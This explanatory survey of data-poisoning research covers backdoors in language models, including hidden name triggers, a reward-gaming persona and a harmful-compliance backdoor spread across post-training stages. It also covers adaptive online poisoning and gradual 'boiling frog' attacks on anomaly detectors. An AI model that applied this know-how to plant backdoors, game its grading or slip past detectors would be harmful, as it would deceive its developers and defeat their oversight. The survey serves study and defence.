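The wording of the poison may matter too. Hu and colleagues suggest that their plain statements outlasted the imitated conversations because post-training can overwrite how a model responds but doesn't correct factual claims it has learned. However, they used a large amount of poison, and even their largest model was small by current standards.

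These attackers did nothing special to make their backdoors last, but others do. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests backdoors against successive rounds of fine-tuning that the attacker cannot control or predict.

### When the trainer moves last

Later training is most dangerous to a one-shot attack when the trainer knows about the attack. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studies a case where the attackers are people trying to protect their privacy. Companies collect photos from the web to train facial recognition systems. Tools such as Fawkes and LowKey let people make small changes to their photos before posting them, so that a system trained on the altered photos won't recognise those people in unaltered ones, such as security camera images.

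The systems in the main experiments turn each photo into a list of features. To identify someone in a new photo $x$, they find the stored photo $x_j$ with the most similar features and return the name attached to it:

$$j^* = \arg\min_j \lVert g(x) - g(x_j) \rVert$$

Here $g$ is the network that computes the features. The protection tools alter a person's posted photos so that their features no longer match those of ordinary photos of the same person. The tools need a network to test the changes on. Their makers don't know which network a company will use, so they choose some well-known ones and hope the changes will fool others as well.

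Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that altering photos can't protect people from facial recognition for long. Once a company has copied a photo, the person can't change the alterations in it, but the company can keep it for years and train new systems on it. Faces also change slowly, and a system trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. If the company finds a method that defeats an old version of a tool, it can therefore train only on photos from when that version was in use and ignore everything posted since. To protect the person, the alterations have to fool every system the company might build while the photo remains useful.

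The company can defeat the tool without studying it, by using a different network. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against every network except the one it was designed to fool. An updated version from April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on its new target and also fooled several older networks, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out the month before. LowKey, published in January 2021, fooled MagFace but failed against a system that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released the same month as LowKey.

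People who had used the original Fawkes couldn't regain protection by switching to the update. When half of a person's photos were treated with the old version and half with the new one, the network that the update was designed to fool had an error rate of only 6%.

A company that doesn't want to wait for better networks can run the tool on photos and train its own network on the results. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the tools on photos of other people and trained a network to recognise both the original and altered versions. Before this training, the tools had raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. Afterwards, the system recognised protected people as accurately as everyone else. A tool that altered each person's photos in a different, secret way might prevent this, but it would still be vulnerable to a company that waited for better networks.

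The experiments used curated photos of celebrities and protected one person at a time, which may have made recognition easier than it would be in practice. But they were based on the assumption that people had altered all of their photos, and even one unaltered photo online greatly reduced the protection.

Artists now face the same problem. Glaze and NightShade alter images to stop image generators from learning an artist's style. Glaze makes the style harder to extract, while NightShade teaches the model to associate it with unrelated concepts (University of Cambridge, 2025). Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) developed LightShed to undo this protection. It first checks whether a known tool has altered an image. It learns what the tool's alterations look like from publicly available examples, and then removes them so that the image can be used for training again. According to the University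 of Cambridge, LightShed detected NightShade images with 99.98% accuracy.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) finds that ordinary image-editing models can remove the protection, and warns that the threat may grow as these models improve.

The trainer's advantage is smaller when old data loses its value. A facial recognition company can ignore recent photos because old ones still show the same face, but spam changes, so the owner of a spam filter can't rely as much on mail from before an attack. The trainer also needs a reason to look for a better method. Photo protection tools are public, and a facial recognition company can check whether its system recognises people, but a model's owner may see no sign of a hidden backdoor.

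### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the results so far, clean data has either weakened the poison or left it largely intact. In some experiments in *Homeopathic Learning*, clean data strengthened it.

The simplest of these used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The patch and the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 always appeared together, so the network could learn to associate the label "7" with either one. When the researchers put the patch on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7s.

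They then added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 with the correct labels. The shapes of those digits no longer predicted the label "7", but the patch still did, and the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead reduced it to 6.2%. Patched images of the digits 0 to 4 fooled the network almost every time with or without the clean data, so in this case the clean data extended an existing backdoor.

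In language models, the change could be from no backdoor at all to a strong one. The backdoor that makes a model answer in German when a prompt mentions Michael came from lists of numbers. A model instructed to answer only in German wrote the lists in response to prompts containing the name. The lists contained no German, but training on one model's output can pass its traits to another model of the same kind. After training on 5,000 of these lists, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for prompts that didn't mention Michael, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned him and still answered other prompts in English. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

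Another experiment used 600 examples in which the model gave Michael bird names that are no longer in use. These examples alone made Qwen3-8B answer Michael's other questions like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which the model gave people with other names current bird names raised this to 71.9%. Another language model judged these answers leniently. When a person checked a sample of a different model's answers that the judge had counted, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona.

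*Homeopathic Learning* proposes a simple regression model to explain the pattern. It predicts how strongly the planted behaviour appears when the trigger turns up in an ordinary conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The constant $a$ represents how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task, and $c$ how hard it is to link it to the trigger. The model assumes that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, so training without clean data links the behaviour to the task.

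With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises $L$ to about 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03. The number-list experiments fit this prediction. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the model never answered in German.

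Other experiments were less clear-cut. One used examples of a model gaming its grading under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. When these examples were the only training data, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions under that prompt were misaligned. The rate was 15.7% when clean answers to similar tasks made up 80% of the data, and 9.7% when general instruction data replaced those clean answers. So the clean data doesn't always have to match the poison closely.

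This matters for an owner who retrains from scratch on a full archive and counts on new clean data to dilute the poison. New examples that resemble the poison but lack its trigger could activate a backdoor that didn't work in earlier versions of the model. The experiments mixed the poison with the clean data, so they don't show whether the same thing happens when a model learns the poison first and sees the clean data only later.

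The language-model experiments used only two small models and poison the researchers had made themselves. The effect also depended on the optimiser, the method that turns errors into parameter updates. Changing it from AdamW to plain gradient descent stopped a model from learning the German backdoor. Clean data isn't always necessary, since one of the models learned the backdoor from poison alone once there were about 50,000 examples.

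Making a model unlearn clean data can strengthen a backdoor too. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attacker who plants a deliberately weak backdoor, then gives the owner a set of clean examples to make the model unlearn. The backdoor reaches full strength only after the model has unlearned them. The poison never changes, but the attacker has to act a second time to activate it.

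### Choosing a refresh

The kind of refresh that helps depends on how the poison works. If the attacker tuned the poison to a particular network, switching to a new architecture can stop it working even if it remains in the data, so the owner gains by waiting for better models. If the poison trains the model to associate a trigger with a behaviour, a new model will probably learn the same association, and a larger one may learn it better. Retraining from scratch is then a reliable remedy only if the owner removes the poison first.

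Clean post-training is a weaker remedy. It left most of the planted behaviours in place, and the one attack that clearly failed was tested on models that may have been too small to carry it out. Adding clean data to the archive can either weaken or strengthen a backdoor, so an owner who relies on dilution needs to test each new model for backdoors, even if the previous one seemed safe and all the data added since is clean.

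## How an online attacker plans a sequence of poisons

An online attacker can keep adding poison as the model changes, but has a harder planning problem than a one-shot attacker. Each poison changes the model, which affects what the next poison can achieve, and the attacker has to choose each one without seeing later data.

### Poisoning as a control problem

In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang and colleagues treat the attack as a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics that deals with steering a changing system at the lowest cost. The attacker sits between the data source and the learner. In round $t$, an example $z_t$ arrives from a distribution $P$ that the attacker doesn't know. The attacker sees the example and the current model $\theta_t$, and can pass on an altered example $a_t$ instead of the original. The learner then makes one update:

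$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t)$$

In control terms, $\theta_t$ and $z_t$ together are the state of the system, and $a_t$ is the action. The attacker knows the update rule $f$ and all the data so far, and may also have collected some examples before the attack. They cannot change an example the learner has already used.

Each round has a running cost for the attacker:

$$g(\theta_t, z_t, a_t) = g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t) + \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t)$$

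The first term measures how much the attacker changed the example. The second measures how far the model is from the attacker's goal, for instance its distance from a target model, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters compared with the size of the change. The attacker wants the lowest expected total over all rounds,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t g(\theta_t, z_t, a_t)\right]$$

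where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rounds count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost counts for half as much if it comes 69 rounds later.

This attacker faces a penalty for changing data but no fixed limit, so they may alter every example by any amount if the effect on the model outweighs the penalty. The results therefore don't directly show what someone could do with 1% of the data. Bose and colleagues used a similar formulation for defense, basing their certificates against adaptive attackers on it.

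### Planning ahead and acting once

An attacker who knew $P$ could in principle work out the best action for every state. An online attacker doesn't know $P$, so they use the examples seen so far as an estimate of it and plan with that.

Suppose the attacker looks 100 rounds ahead. One real example has just arrived, and they draw 99 more from their records to stand in for future ones. They can use the update rule to work out which models would result from any set of alterations, so they use standard optimisation software to search for the 100 altered examples with the lowest discounted cost. They pass only the first of these to the learner and discard the rest. The next real example will probably differ from the one they drew, so they add it to their records and plan again from the new model. Engineers call this model predictive control. Because the attacker replans every round, a bad guess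 about the future affects only one action before they can correct it.

Solving a new optimisation problem in every round is slow, so Zhang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. The attacker simulates the learner on data collected before the attack and trains two neural networks. The first, called the policy, outputs an alteration for any given state, and the second estimates the total penalty that would follow. Training adjusts the policy to choose alterations with lower estimated penalties. In the experiments, the attacker trained the policy once, before the attack, and then used it in every round. The attack is still adaptive because each alteration depends on the current model, even though the policy stays fixed.

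### The cost of not knowing the data

How much does the attacker lose by planning with an estimate? Let $\epsilon$ be the total difference between the estimated and true distributions, $\int |\hat P(z) - P(z)|\,dz$, and let $C_{\max}$ be the highest possible cost of a single round. Zhang and colleagues proved that the extra cost is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\, \epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound compares the online attacker with one who knows $P$ but not which examples will come next, so it doesn't cover everything an attacker who could foresee those examples would gain. If the data come from a finite set of possible examples, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples seen, so four times as much data halves it.

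The bound is very loose, though. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it equals 9,900 $C_{\max}\epsilon$, while no attacker's total cost can exceed 100 $C_{\max}$, so the bound is uninformative until $\epsilon$ falls to about 0.01. It also assumes that the attacker solves the planning problem perfectly. Still, it establishes that an attacker who can watch a stable data source will eventually lose very little by not knowing the distribution.

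In federated learning, an attacker can't watch the data source directly, because other participants keep their data private. In *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, Li, Sun and Zheng instead have the malicious participants reconstruct approximate training examples from changes in the shared model. These participants use the examples to build a simulator, train an attack policy in it, and then send the server altered model updates. The policy did more damage than existing attacks, many of which aim only at the next round. This was true even when the attackers trained it only on their own data, although reconstructing other participants' data improved it further. Observation has a drawback here too, since observing for longer leaves fewer rounds in which to attack.

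### What planning gained

Zhang and colleagues first tested their methods on a small clustering problem. The data were single numbers from two overlapping groups centred on −1 and 1. The learner kept an estimate of each centre and moved it slightly towards each new example, mostly adjusting whichever estimate was closer. The estimates started at −2 and 2, and clean data would pull them inwards. The attacker wanted to push them outwards to −3 and 3. Every attacker faced the same stream of 500 examples.

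| Attacker | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3643 |
| Greedy | 3372 |
| Planning ahead | 1265 |
| Learned policy | 1267 |
| Clairvoyant | 1256 |

The greedy attacker minimised only the current round's cost and achieved about 11% of the clairvoyant attacker's saving. The planner achieved more than 99% of it without access to future data.

A rough calculation shows why the greedy attacker, who counts only the immediate benefit of each change, did so badly. Changing an example by $\Delta$ adds a penalty of $\Delta^2$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the change moves the nearest centre by only $0.01\Delta$. When that centre is one unit from its target, the move reduces the penalty on the model's position by about $0.2\Delta$, given the value of $\lambda$ in this test. An attacker who counts that reduction once should choose $\Delta = 0.1$, which barely affects the learner. But the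 centre stays roughly where the attacker put it, apart from a slow pull from later data, so the reduction recurs in the following rounds. If the attacker counts it 50 times, the best choice is $\Delta = 5$.

This is why the planned attacks made large changes at the beginning, despite the high penalty for them. Moving the centres early reduced the penalty in every later round, and once the centres were near their targets, the attacker could hold them there with smaller changes. A low learning rate reduces the immediate effect of each poison, but later clean data also takes longer to undo that effect, so a low rate doesn't necessarily protect the victim from such an attacker.

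Zhang and colleagues then ran the attacks on five real datasets for clustering and five for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. The data included banknote measurements, medical records and handwritten digits, and the learner's starting model and the attacker's target were chosen at random. The planned and learned attacks were again close to optimal. However, each stream was drawn at random from a fixed dataset, so past examples were a reliable guide to future ones. Planning would be harder against a spam filter, because the mail changes over time.

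### A greedy attack that works

A later analysis seems to contradict these results. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, found that greedy attacks could do almost as well as clairvoyant ones. They used a teacher-student model, in which a "teacher" supplies the correct labels and a "student" learns from them. The attacker sits between the two and changes the labels:

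$$y^\dagger = (1-a)\,y^{\text{teacher}} + a\,y^{\text{target}}$$

With $a = 0$, the student receives the correct label, and with $a = 1$, it receives the label the attacker wants it to learn. Values outside this range overshoot these labels. The attacker's objective again penalizes each change and the student's distance from the target, and the parameter $C$ sets the weight on changes.

"Greedy" has different meanings in the two papers. Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker chooses the action that minimises the current running cost. In their logistic regression task, that cost depends on the model before the update, which the current action cannot affect. Under a literal reading of the definition, the attacker should therefore leave every example unchanged. In the clustering task, the cost uses the centres after the update, so the greedy attacker has a reason to act, but it counts the benefit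 for only one round.

The greedy attacker that Margiotta and colleagues study minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g_{\text{per},\,t} + \tilde\gamma\, g_{\text{nef},\,t+1}\right]$$

which includes the student's position after the next update, multiplied by a weight $\tilde\gamma$. The attacker chooses this weight by simulating the long-run cost on past data. For a linear student with $D$ inputs and learning rate $\eta$, a suitable value is $D/\eta$. That comes to 50 in their simulations, so the attacker treats an improvement in the next round as if it were worth 50 times as much. The weight stands in for all the later rounds in which the improvement will persist.

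The results don't really conflict, because one greedy attacker ignores the lasting effects of each change, while the other accounts for them when choosing the weight. An attacker with a good estimate of how long the learner will retain a change can therefore skip most of the planning.

Some uncertainty remains about short attacks, because Margiotta and colleagues compared costs after the student had settled, using the last 1,000 of 100,000 batches, while the planner in the clustering test gained a lot from its first moves. On one shared stream, though, the greedy and clairvoyant attacks moved the student along almost the same path from the start, with the greedy attacker usually making slightly larger changes.

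In the long-run comparison, using the same value of $a$ in every round was the worst strategy, even when the attacker had chosen the best constant value by simulation. Clairvoyant attacks did best, followed by greedy attacks and then reinforcement learning, which also needed much more data and computation. Margiotta and colleagues couldn't calculate the clairvoyant attack for a neural network, even one with two layers, so it is unknown how close greedy attacks come to the optimum there.

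### Batch size and partial control

Small batches favoured the greedy attacker. For a linear student, Margiotta and colleagues found that the average student eventually moves a fraction

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C + 1}$$

of the way from the correct model to the attacker's target, where $P$ is the batch size. With $C = 1$, this is 75% when examples arrive one at a time, 55% in batches of ten and 50% in very large batches. An attacker who sees one example can tailor the change to it, but in this version of the attack they must apply the same $a$ to a whole batch. If they can choose a separate value for each example, the figure returns to 75% whatever the batch size.

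When the attacker's target is to reverse every label and the batches are very large, a linear student remains completely accurate until it has moved halfway to the target, and then gets everything wrong. A defender who monitored only accuracy would get little warning that an attack was close to succeeding. With smaller batches, accuracy falls more gradually.

The attacker has much less influence if they can alter only part of each batch. With very large batches and access to a fraction $\rho$ of the examples, the attacker moves the student about $1/(C/\rho + 1)$ of the way. For $C = 1$, an attacker with access to 10% of the data moves the student about 9% of the way, compared with 50% for one who controls all of it. These figures assume that the attacker doesn't compensate for the clean examples, but they still suggest that an owner who updates in large batches and mixes in trusted data has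 a considerable advantage.

Margiotta and colleagues saw both the sudden loss of accuracy and the effect of batch size in tests on images. They attacked small models that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and large pretrained networks that distinguished cats from dogs and had only their final layer trained. None of the models had any defence.

### Choosing which examples to change

An attacker with a fixed budget must also decide where to spend it. Wang and Chaudhuri worked on this for a clairvoyant attacker who can change up to $K$ examples. Such an attacker can trace the effect of an early example $x_i$ on a much later model $w_t$:

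$$\text{effect of } x_i = \nabla F(w_t)^\top J_{t-1}\, J_{t-2} \cdots J_{i+1}\, B_i$$

Here $F$ measures the attacker's success, the matrix $B_i$ gives the effect of the example on the next model, and each matrix $J_s$ gives the effect of model $w_s$ on model $w_{s+1}$. The factors, read from right to left, track the effect of a small change to the example. The change alters the next model, each later update passes on some of that alteration, and the first factor gives the effect of what remains on $F$. The attacker can then adjust each chosen example in the direction that increases $F$ the most.

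An attacker can't try every choice of examples, since there are more than $10^{19}$ ways to pick 10 from a stream of 400. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore tested three shortcuts. The Incremental attack repeatedly adjusts whichever example currently has the largest effect, until it has changed $K$ of them. Its search is greedy, but it takes later models into account. The Interval attack tries blocks of $K$ consecutive examples and keeps the best one. Teach-and-Reinforce places some of the poisoned examples at the start of the stream, to teach the learner a wrong rule, and spaces the rest evenly to stop clean data from correcting it.

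The Incremental and Interval attacks were generally the most effective when only the final model mattered. Teach-and-Reinforce was the best overall when every model in the sequence mattered, because a single block of poison mostly affects the models trained soon afterwards. The attacks worked well on images of digits and clothing and on spam data, but not on a simple two-dimensional artificial dataset. Flipping the labels of $K$ examples did less damage than the best of these attacks.

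All three attacks did more damage when the learning rate fell quickly. In that case, Teach-and-Reinforce usually worked best when the attacker used three-quarters of the budget at the start. As a defence, Wang and Chaudhuri suggest making predictions with the average of many recent models, so that no small group of examples has too much influence, but they did not test this.

### Preparing the model for a final batch

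Using much of the poison early makes sense when the attacker benefits from every round of damage, but less so if the owner monitors the model and will stop training when accuracy falls. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who keeps accuracy roughly steady while making the model fragile, then makes accuracy collapse with a single update.

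To see how this works, consider the loss on validation data after the final batch. For a small learning rate $\beta$, it is approximately

$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{T+1}) \approx L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T) - \beta\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)^\top \nabla L_{\text{final}}(\theta_T)$$

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and training on the batch reduces the validation loss. The attacker wants the product to be negative, so that the update makes the model worse. An ordinary attack can change only the final batch, but the accumulative attack also uses earlier batches to move $\theta_T$ to a point where the final batch will do more harm. At each step, the attacker looks at the current model and slightly alters the incoming images so that the update still improves accuracy on ordinary data but also lowers the product of the two gradients.

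Pang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories. In the online learning test, an ordinary poisoned batch reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 80.9%. With preparation, accuracy fell to 80.0% before the final batch and to 71.1% after it. Raising the momentum setting of the learner's optimiser during preparation increased the drop from the final batch from 9 points to 11, but an attacker who controls only the data couldn't change that setting.

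The most striking result came from a simulation of federated learning, in which the attacker altered the model updates themselves. After 1,000 preparatory steps, accuracy was still 82.1%, and one more update reduced it to 27.7%. An ordinary attack under the same limit on update size reduced accuracy only from 83.4% to 72.1%. Without a limit, an ordinary attack could also destroy the model in one step, so preparation helps an attacker most when the owner restricts large updates. A limit ten times stricter kept accuracy at 69.5% after the prepared attack, and one a hundred times stricter kept it at 81.0%, but strict limits also slow normal learning.

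Because the final batch in the federated test was clean, an owner who inspected it after the collapse would find nothing wrong. The model saved just before that batch would probably still be fragile, so the owner would have to restore a version from before the preparation began. But the attacker needs a lot of information, including the model's current state and the contents of the final batch.

Despite some resemblance, this isn't a backdoor, because the damage happens during training and affects ordinary inputs.

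### Spreading poison over stages of training

An attacker who cannot reach every batch may still have access to several of the datasets that a developer uses one after another. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this case on language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker plants a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a particular phrase. The poison for each stage is fixed in advance, so the attack is online but not adaptive.

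Poisoning only the supervised fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked after fine-tuning, but clean preference training with DPO reduced its success rate to almost zero. The early poison still left some trace, since it made poison in the preference data more effective. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the preference data gave 100%, and the backdoor took hold faster.

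The budgets compared aren't quite equal, because each percentage is of a different dataset. The 0.5% is a share of only the examples in which the model refuses a harmful request, so it comes to about 22 of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples. A few early poisons therefore made a noticeable difference. But adding more of them couldn't make up for too little poison later. With 2% at the first stage and 0.5% at the second, the success rate was only 60.8%.

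Combining the two poisons mattered even more when the developer replaced DPO with reinforcement learning guided by a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences to score answers. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the preference data had almost no effect, but poisoning both worked on the larger models. A developer who tested the two poisoned datasets separately would have concluded that both were safe.

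An extra clean stage could disrupt the plan. When Sanderson and colleagues put clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned reinforcement learning, it suppressed the backdoor so thoroughly that the later poison couldn't restore it. However, a backdoor planted during DPO itself persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

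## Gradual poisoning of detectors that are retrained on recent data

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alert when something doesn't fit. Network operators use them to catch previously unseen attacks, and industrial plants use them to catch physically implausible sensor readings. Normal activity changes over time, so operators keep retraining their detectors, usually on recent data that raised no alert.

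Leaving out flagged data keeps obvious attacks out of the training set, but a patient attacker can get around this by sending slightly unusual data that the detector still accepts, waiting for it to retrain on that data, and then sending slightly more unusual data. This is called a "boiling frog" attack, after the story that a frog will stay in a pot of water if it heats up slowly enough. Its success depends largely on how long old data influences the detector and how much of the new data comes from the attacker.

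### How memory affects the attacker's cost

The easiest detector to analyse is the centroid detector, the sphere that Barreno and colleagues studied. It accepts any point within a fixed radius of the mean of its training data. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) considered an attacker who wants this detector to accept one particular malicious input from outside the sphere. The attacker can add training data but can't change existing data. The attacker also always knows where the centre is, which Kloft and Laskov consider realistic because someone who can eavesdrop on the same traffic can estimate it.

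As before, the attacker places each poison on the edge of the sphere, on the side facing the target, because the detector would reject anything farther out and anything closer in would move the centre less. Suppose the detector starts with $n$ clean points, keeps all its data and updates after every new point. The $k$-th poison $x_k$ is then one point among $n+k$, so the centre moves from $c_{k-1}$ to

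$$c_k = c_{k-1} + \frac{1}{n+k}\,(x_k - c_{k-1})$$

The poison $x_k$ lies exactly one radius from the old centre, so this is a move of $1/(n+k)$ radii. After $i$ poisons, the total displacement in radii is

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The inequality holds because each term is smaller than the area under the curve $1/x$ between $n+k-1$ and $n+k$, and those areas add up to the logarithm. An attacker who needs a displacement of $D$ must therefore send at least $n(e^D - 1)$ poisons. Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the number of poisons required grows exponentially with distance.

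Retraining still helps this attacker, but much less than in Barreno and colleagues' calculation, which included no clean data to outweigh the poison. Sixteen poisoned points moved the centre by about 3.4 radii in that calculation, but would move it by only about 0.016 radii if the training data also included 1,000 clean points.

A detector that never forgets also adapts slowly to legitimate changes, so Kloft and Laskov turned to detectors with a fixed memory of $n$ points. In the simplest version, every new point gets a weight of $1/n$ and the weights of all the older points shrink to make room:

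$$c_k = c_{k-1} + \frac{1}{n}\,(x_k - c_{k-1})$$

Each poisoned point now moves the centre by $1/n$ radii no matter how many came before, so $D_i = i/n$. Deleting a random old point each time gives the same result on average.

An ordinary training window drops the oldest point instead. Kloft and Laskov treat this as essentially equivalent, but a further calculation from their update rule suggests it is worse for the defender. At first, each poison replaces a clean point that is already behind the centre, so the mean moves by more than $1/n$. Later, when the window contains only poison, the average point arrived half a window ago. Each poison was one radius ahead of the centre when it arrived, so the centre must have moved one radius in half a window, or two radii per window.

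The table shows how many poisons the attacker needs when $n = 1{,}000$ and the attacker supplies all the new data. The last column comes from this further calculation and is approximate.

| Displacement needed | All data kept | Older points fade | Oldest point dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 198 | 180 | 166 |
| 1 radius | 1,719 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 | 1,670 |
| 5 radii | 147,414 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

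A long memory therefore protects well against distant targets but very little against nearby ones. Doubling $n$ doubles the attacker's effort in every column, but it also makes the detector slower to adapt to real changes.

Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule in which each new point replaces its nearest neighbour. In simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poison points, even though the rule keeps a varied set of points and new poison tends to replace old poison. The centre moved faster when the data had more dimensions, and with enough dimensions the rule was less secure than letting old points fade.

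### An attacker with a share of the data

The case where an attacker supplies all the new data is extreme, and the attack would be hard to miss, because a detector whose centre had moved three radii would reject everything in its original sphere. In practice, clean data keeps arriving and pulls the centre back.

Kloft and Laskov model this by letting each new point come from the attacker with probability $v$. The clean points average out to the original centre, and for now the detector accepts all of them. When the centre is $D$ radii from where it started, a poison moves it $1/n$ outwards and a clean point moves it back by $D/n$ on average. If $\bar D_k$ is the expected displacement after $k$ new points, then

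$$\bar D_{k+1} = \bar D_k + \frac{1}{n}\bigl[\,v - (1-v)\,\bar D_k\,\bigr]$$

The centre stops moving, on average, when the two pulls balance, which happens at

$$\bar D = \frac{v}{1-v}$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can therefore move the centre by only about 0.053 radii on average, even if the attack never ends. This is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential number of points needed to poison a detector that keeps all its past data.

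The window length $n$ doesn't appear in the limit, so memory affects how fast the centre moves but not how far. The limit is the same if the detector keeps all its data. Starting from 1,000 clean points, an attacker who supplies 5% of the new points moves the centre nine-tenths of the way to the limit after about 2,400 new points if old data loses weight over time, and after about 10,300 if the detector keeps it all.

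This attacker is adaptive, because the position of each poison depends on where the centre is now. How much does that help? Kloft and Laskov don't make the comparison, but their update rule also gives the limit for an attacker who sends the same point every time, on the edge of the original sphere. As the centre approaches this point, each copy moves it less, by $(1-D)/n$ instead of $1/n$:

$$\bar D_{k+1} = \bar D_k + \frac{1}{n}\bigl[\,v(1-\bar D_k) - (1-v)\bar D_k\,\bigr] = \bar D_k + \frac{1}{n}\,(v - \bar D_k)$$

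The limit is now $v$. In practice, the attacker would place the point slightly inside the edge so that the detector doesn't reject it when the centre moves randomly. With 5% of the data, the adaptive attacker achieves a displacement of 0.053 radii and the non-adaptive attacker 0.05, so adapting gains almost nothing. With half the data, the displacements are 1 and 0.5 radii, so adapting doubles the displacement.

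An attacker may achieve even that gain without watching the detector. Kloft and Laskov showed that random variation in the centre's position disappears as the window and the number of updates grow. An attacker who knows $n$ and $v$ could therefore predict the centre's path and move the poison outwards on a fixed schedule.

### Stopping when false alarms rise

The limit of $v/(1-v)$ relies on the detector accepting all clean data. But as the sphere moves, some normal points fall outside it, and the detector stops learning from them. The attacker's share of the accepted data then rises, which moves the sphere further and excludes more normal points.

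Kloft and Laskov's solution is to monitor false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a fraction $\alpha$ of normal data, the operator restores a safe version and temporarily stops the updates. The expected displacement is then at most

$$\frac{v + \alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}$$

With $v = 0.05$, this comes to 0.058 radii if the operator tolerates 0.5% false alarms and 0.080 if they tolerate 2.5%. The operator needs enough data to measure the false-alarm rate reliably, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it.

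They tested their results on 2,950 real requests to web servers and 20 types of attack on web software. The detector represented each request by the three-character sequences it contained. An arbitrary set of these sequences may not fit together into a valid request, so they made the poison by joining pieces of real requests and putting the result in a part of the request that web servers are supposed to ignore.

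When all the new data came from the attacker and each new point replaced its nearest neighbour, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the original 250 training points. The malicious requests were already close to normal traffic. In a second test, with 1,000 training points, they typically lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere. At such distances, keeping all the data would have helped the defender very little.

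Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic helped more. The formula predicted that the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. For one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, simulated poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Sending that much traffic to a popular website would be expensive, but it might be easy on a little-used server or at night.

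### Boiling the frog on a backbone network

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a more complex detector, which monitors the links between the hubs of a large network. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data varies most. Normal traffic varies mainly in a few directions, so the detector keeps the top four and measures how much of each new observation $y$ they leave unexplained:

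$$\text{residual} = \lVert y - P P^\top y \rVert$$

Here $y$ lists the traffic on every link, relative to its average, and the columns of $P$ are the four directions. A large residual raises an alert.

The attacker controls one hub and wants to flood a route with traffic without raising an alert. In the week before the flood, they send extra traffic of varying volume along the same route. PCA chooses the directions in which traffic varies most, so its four directions turn towards the route, and the detector starts to treat surges there as normal. If a flood of size $s$ is at an angle $\phi$ to the space spanned by the four directions, its residual is $s \sin\phi$. Reducing the angle from 90° to 30° would halve the residual.

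Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on data from Abilene, a network with 12 hubs. After training on clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the links along the route doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. These traffic increases are relative to those links alone, so the extra traffic was a much smaller share of the whole network's. The attack worked better when the attacker added the most traffic while the hub was already busy, which requires observing the hub but not the detector.

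Spreading the poisoning over several weeks made it more effective. When the attacker increased the extra traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of attacks after three weeks.

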